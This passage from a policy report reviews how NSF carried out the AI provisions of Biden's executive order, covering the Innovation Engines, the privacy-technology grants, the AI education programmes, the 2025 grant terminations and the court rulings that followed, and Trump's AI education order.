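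As with the institutes, the competition was well under way before the order. NSF had already chosen 34 semifinalists and expected to announce the winners in autumn 2023. It later narrowed the field to 16 finalists, according to *NSF Announces First Winners of Major 'Engine' Awards* (Taylor, 2024). If NSF had kept to its schedule, it might have made the awards before Biden signed the order or shortly after.

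None of the ten Engines has AI in its name. They cover subjects such as semiconductors, water, textiles, energy storage and farming. The Biden administration pointed to Wake Forest's project, the Piedmont Triad Regenerative Medicine Engine in North Carolina, to show that NSF had met the requirement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists it as an example of the new Engines, including those "with a focus on advancing AI".

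This description is generous. The award's public summary on HigherGov, a website that tracks federal spending, gives the technical focus as standardised materials and processes for making regenerative medicine treatments, which aim to repair or replace damaged tissues and organs. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Innovation Engines Awards* (2024), published the same day that the administration presented the Engine as an AI project, describes the Engine without mentioning AI.

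AI could well be useful in this work, for instance in controlling tissue manufacturing, but NSF does not appear to have published how much of the Engine's budget or research involves it. Since work on AI-related workforce needs also counted, NSF can reasonably claim to have formally met the requirement. However, there is little evidence that the order led NSF to choose a different Engine or changed what this one did.

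The Engine seems to have continued past its first two years, which ended in early 2026. NSF still lists it, now as the NSF Regenerative Medicine Engine, and credits it with attracting about $300 million in investment, creating more than 720 jobs and training over 1,500 people. None of the headline results concerns AI. NSF does not say how much it has paid the Engine since the initial $15 million. NSF counts only nine Engines in its 2027 budget request, so one of the other nine original Engines may have dropped out.

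In 2026, NSF chose 12 more Engines across 20 states on the same terms, according to SSTI. That competition began under Biden in summer 2024, with 300 letters of intent, and finished under Trump.

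## What did NSF fund in privacy technology, AI education and workforce training?

NSF met its first privacy deadline a day early and opened a new grant programme for privacy technology on the day of its second. It then awarded less than half the money it had expected to spend on that programme. In education, it mostly relabelled money from existing programmes, roughly as Biden had asked. In April 2025, NSF cancelled hundreds of grants, including at least one for AI literacy. Five days later, Trump signed an order that made AI education a priority again.

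### How the privacy technologies work

Hospitals, banks and government agencies hold data that could help researchers but would reveal private information about people if published. Removing names is often not enough, because an outsider can match the remaining details to other records. NSF's grantees work mainly with four privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) that reduce this risk.

The first, differential privacy, adds enough random noise to results that they reveal very little about any one person. More exactly, a method is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the data's owner chooses. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but less accurate results.

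Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug, and 300 of them have. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads tell the truth. Those who get tails toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. About 500 people answer truthfully, and about 150 of them say yes. The other 500 answer at random, and about 250 of them say yes. The researcher sees about 400 yeses, subtracts the 250 random ones and doubles the remaining 150 to get the correct total of 300.

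A yes from any one person does little to prove that they have taken drugs. Someone who has taken drugs says yes 75 per cent of the time, and someone who has not says yes 25 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. This privacy makes the estimate less accurate, and it will often be off by 20 people or more.

The other three PETs protect data while people are using it:

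- Federated learning trains one AI model on data that stays with its owners. Each hospital, for example, trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model to a central computer, which combines them. These changes can still leak some information, so developers often add differential privacy.
- Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Three companies could work out their average salary this way by splitting their figures into random pieces that reveal nothing on their own.
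- A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner. Users still have to trust the company that made the chip.

In its 2024 solicitation *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)*, NSF attributed the slow adoption of privacy technology to factors including cost, legal uncertainty, a shortage of expertise and the immaturity of the technology.

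### The Research Coordination Network

NSF and the Department of Energy announced the privacy research network on 26 February 2024, a day before Biden's deadline, according to the Department of Energy's *NSF and DOE Establish a Research Coordination Network* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington nonprofit that works on data policy, runs the network with a grant from each agency.

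Neither NSF nor the Department of Energy announced the size of its grant to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies* gives the award numbers (2413978 from NSF and DE-SC0024884 from the Department of Energy) but no amounts. NSF had earlier given FPF $300,000 over two years for a similar network, so the new grants are probably far smaller than the $20 million institute awards.

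The network has a group of experts who develop or use PETs and a smaller group of privacy regulators, who look at legal obstacles. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the network's results so far include issue briefs, workshop proceedings and three case studies. One is about using fully homomorphic encryption to prevent financial fraud across jurisdictions. The other two apply differential privacy to end-of-life data and to measuring digital literacy. Biden also wanted the network to develop standards for privacy researchers, but FPF does not list any yet.

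The revocation does not seem to have affected the network. FPF held a workshop in Washington on 10 June 2026 as part of the network, according to *FPF Hosts Frontiers Workshop on Privacy, AI, and Emerging Infrastructure* (2026), and the network is due to run until June 2027. It also appears to have avoided the 2025 grant terminations, even though NSF had announced that the network would study the risks of data sharing for "marginalized and vulnerable groups", and similar wording put many other grants at risk.

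### The PDaSP grants

NSF published the Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP) solicitation on 26 June 2024, the executive order's deadline for NSF's second privacy task, to help agencies and companies adopt privacy-enhancing technologies. Its partners were the Federal Highway Administration, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the chipmaker Intel and the software company VMware.

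NSF offered up to 12 grants for improving particular technologies, up to seven for complete data-sharing systems and up to seven for tools and testbeds. Each project would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million over two or three years. Applicants had to choose a practical use for their work. For example, a team might combine secure multiparty computation with differential privacy so that several organisations could train a fraud-detection model on their separate data.

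Intel and VMware had a "special interest" in confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments. Intel sells processors that support these environments, so it stood to gain if the research succeeded.

The deadline for proposals was 27 September 2024. NSF later announced ten awards, well short of its original plan:

| | Expected in June 2024 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | $23 million | $10.4 million |
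| Number of awards | 26 | 10 |
| Average award | About $885,000 | About $1.04 million |

NSF did not explain the difference. It spent less than planned because it funded fewer projects, though the average award was slightly larger than planned. It may have received too few good proposals, since its planned figures all depended on proposal quality. It may also have had less money or fewer staff. NSF's announcement is undated but does not mention Biden's order, which suggests NSF published it after the order was revoked. If so, NSF was probably choosing the projects while it was losing staff and reviewing its existing grants.

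The ten teams work on data sharing in fields such as healthcare, transport, agriculture and cybersecurity. NSF did not name the projects in the announcement or say how much each partner had contributed. It called the awards "inaugural", which implied that more would follow, but it does not appear to have announced any more. It has since archived the programme's page. The projects seem to be continuing. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute hosts a PDaSP community website, which carried a call for conference talks with an October 2026 deadline.

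The order probably mattered more for NSF's privacy funding than for the institutes. NSF timed both privacy announcements to the order's deadlines, and neither competition seems to have been open before Biden signed it. But the ideas predated the order. NSF also tied both competitions to a national strategy on privacy-preserving data sharing that the White House had published in March 2023, and FPF had already run a privacy research network.

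### EducateAI and ExpandAI

Biden asked NSF to support education using only money and programmes it already had. He similarly asked the Department of Energy to enhance "existing successful training programs" as part of its plan to train 500 researchers.

NSF announced EducateAI at a White House event on 5 December 2023, five weeks after the order, according to its newsletter *A Message from CISE Leadership*. It was meant to bring AI teaching to schools, colleges and adult learners nationwide. But in the letter inviting proposals, *Advancing education for the future AI workforce (EducateAI)*, NSF said it was not "a new competition or a new program". Applicants had to use one of two existing programmes, one for computer science in schools and the other for undergraduate computing. NSF also invited proposals for workshops and small exploratory projects until 31 March 2024.

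In 2024, NSF awarded an estimated $8 million to five EducateAI projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Allocates Funds for EducateAI to Help Develop Future AI Workforce*. The largest known award, $2 million, went to Miami Dade College (2024), which is working with colleges in Houston and Arizona to bring more high school students and adults into AI degrees. The project is part of the college's national AI consortium, which NSF funded separately with $2.8 million from its Advanced Technological Education programme for two-year colleges.

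Another project, LEVEL UP AI, received nearly $1 million for 18 months of discussions and workshops on how universities should expand AI teaching. *NMSU partners with CRA to launch LEVEL UP AI* (Baumann and Hazenbush, 2024) describes it as a successor to an earlier NSF-funded project on undergraduate computing.

NSF published the solicitation *Expanding AI Innovation through Capacity Building and Partnerships (ExpandAI)* (2022) on 17 October 2022, before the order was issued, and expected to spend $10 million to $17 million on 15 to 25 awards in the first year. Only minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), could apply. Institutions new to AI could receive up to $400,000 over two years to build a programme. Those with established AI programmes could receive $300,000 to $700,000 a year for up to four years to work with one of the National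 AI Research Institutes.

NSF announced two rounds of ExpandAI awards around the time of the order:

| Programme | Announced | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpandAI | 31 October 2023 | 11 | $16.3 million |
| ExpandAI | 25 June 2024 | 7 | Nearly $10 million |
| EducateAI | Around September 2024 | 5 | About $8 million |

The Potomac Officers Club's *Academic Institutions Receive Multimillion-Dollar NSF Funding for AI Research Expansion* is the source for the first round's amount. NSF announced that round the day after Biden signed the order, so it must have chosen the winners beforehand. The June 2024 round came from the same 2022 solicitation. It included money for Clark Atlanta University to start what NSF called the first graduate degree programmes in AI at an HBCU, and for Savannah State University to monitor pollution with small, low-cost AI systems.

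Almost half of the roughly $34 million in the table therefore did not result from the order. The rest was probably not additional money, since NSF's total budget fell in 2024. The EducateAI label could still have encouraged teachers to propose AI projects and reviewers to choose them, but NSF does not appear to have published figures that would show this.

EducateAI continued after the executive order was revoked. *NSF's AI Strategy As Part Of Executive Push For National Readiness* (Wolf, 2025) still described it as a current initiative in July 2025. NSF has since archived both the EducateAI letter and the ExpandAI solicitation, which originally allowed colleges to apply until October 2025.

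### The grant terminations of April 2025

On Friday 18 April 2025, NSF published a statement of priorities and cancelled grants that it said did not fit them, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* that NSF had cancelled more than 400 grants by Monday. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, put the number at 402 and the savings at $233 million.

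NSF told researchers that they could not appeal the cancellations. It used a termination clause in its standard grant conditions and offered to cover eligible costs up to the date of cancellation, according to *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* (Coon and Hagen, 2025), a notice to staff at the University of Minnesota. The university lost six grants.

One of the cancelled grants supported AI literacy research by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. It had more than a year left. Fiesler, who had three NSF grants, told Miller and Zimmer that this was "the one that I thought was totally safe". NSF gave no official explanation, but Fiesler suspected that the problem was the word "misinformation" in the grant's summary.

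Revoking Biden's order did not cause these terminations, since NSF could have cancelled the same grants with the order still in force. NSF cited its own new priorities, which closely matched Trump's separate orders against DEI. NSF's stated reason also mattered in court because a judge had already temporarily barred it from ending grants to comply with Trump's orders. NSF maintained that its April cancellations did not violate that ruling.

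Biden's AI education policy was particularly vulnerable under the new priorities because he had asked for a "diverse" AI workforce, NSF had designed EducateAI around inclusion, and ExpandAI was open only to minority-serving institutions. It is unclear how many awards NSF cancelled from either programme. An NSF programme director told Miller and Zimmer that most of the first awards cancelled were from the divisions for research on learning and for equity in science education.

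### What the courts decided

Six researchers at the University of California sued in June 2025 over grants cancelled by NSF and two other agencies. On 23 June, Judge Rita Lin ordered the agencies to reinstate such grants across the university, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*. NSF then suspended grants to the university's Los Angeles campus on 30 July, as part of a dispute in which the administration accused the campus of antisemitism. Lin ruled on 12 August that her order covered these suspensions, and NSF restored the grants immediately, according to Science (2026).

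On 26 May 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled partly in the government's favor in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026). *9th Circ. Backs Reinstating DEI Grants Nixed By Trump* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judges backed reinstating grants that the agencies had ended because of Trump's DEI orders, but not those ended without explanation. *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants*, by the law firm Feldesman (2026), puts the value of the reinstated grants at about $324 million across all three agencies, but NSF's share is not clear.

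These rulings are preliminary and apply only to University of California researchers, so they do not help Fiesler in Colorado. Even in California, a grant like Fiesler's might not qualify, because NSF gave no specific reason for ending it.

### A new mandate for AI education

Trump signed Executive Order 14277 on 23 April 2025, the Wednesday after NSF cancelled Fiesler's grant. Its stated policy is to promote "AI literacy and proficiency among Americans" (Federal Register, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, 2025). Trump put NSF's director on a new White House task force on AI education and gave NSF until 21 August 2025 to take steps to prioritise research on using AI in education. He also told NSF to create training for teachers.

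Like Biden, Trump told NSF to use existing programmes for the training and provided no money. He mainly changed the audience and purpose, focusing on schoolchildren and their teachers without mentioning diversity, whereas Biden wanted a diverse workforce.

NSF responded with two letters inviting proposals and a solicitation, STEM K-12, for research on how AI and other new technologies can improve science and mathematics teaching. The letters offered existing NSF grantees additional money, one for expanding AI teaching in schools and the other for AI courses and job training for high school students. The first letter was out by September 2025 and depended on "availability of funds", as Alfonso-Durruty (2025) noted in *New NSF DCL Supplement for K-12 AI Education*. NSF does not appear to have published how much it has paid out under either letter.

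The clearest new commitment is an $11 million award to the Computer Science Teachers Association, which NSF said would put Trump's order into action. The award is larger than all the 2024 EducateAI awards combined. The association will run summer courses in at least nine states over two years, followed by support from local teacher networks, and will study how teachers use what they learn. NSF expects to train 2,500 to 3,000 teachers, at roughly $3,700 to $4,400 each. It also expects the programme to reach 500,000 to 600,000 students, based on an assumed 200 students per teacher.

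Trump also told agencies to consider making AI a priority in their scholarships. In fiscal 2026, NSF made the first awards under CyberAICorps, an expansion of an older scheme that pays for students' cybersecurity training in return for government service. Fourteen universities will teach students to use AI for cyber defence and to build AI systems that can withstand attacks. NSF did not give a total for the awards.

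NSF's current list of AI education programmes, *Developing the SI Workforce of the Future* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), includes neither EducateAI nor ExpandAI. It does include Advanced Technological Education. That programme funded Miami Dade's AI consortium under Biden, and its grantees can apply for the high school money under Trump.
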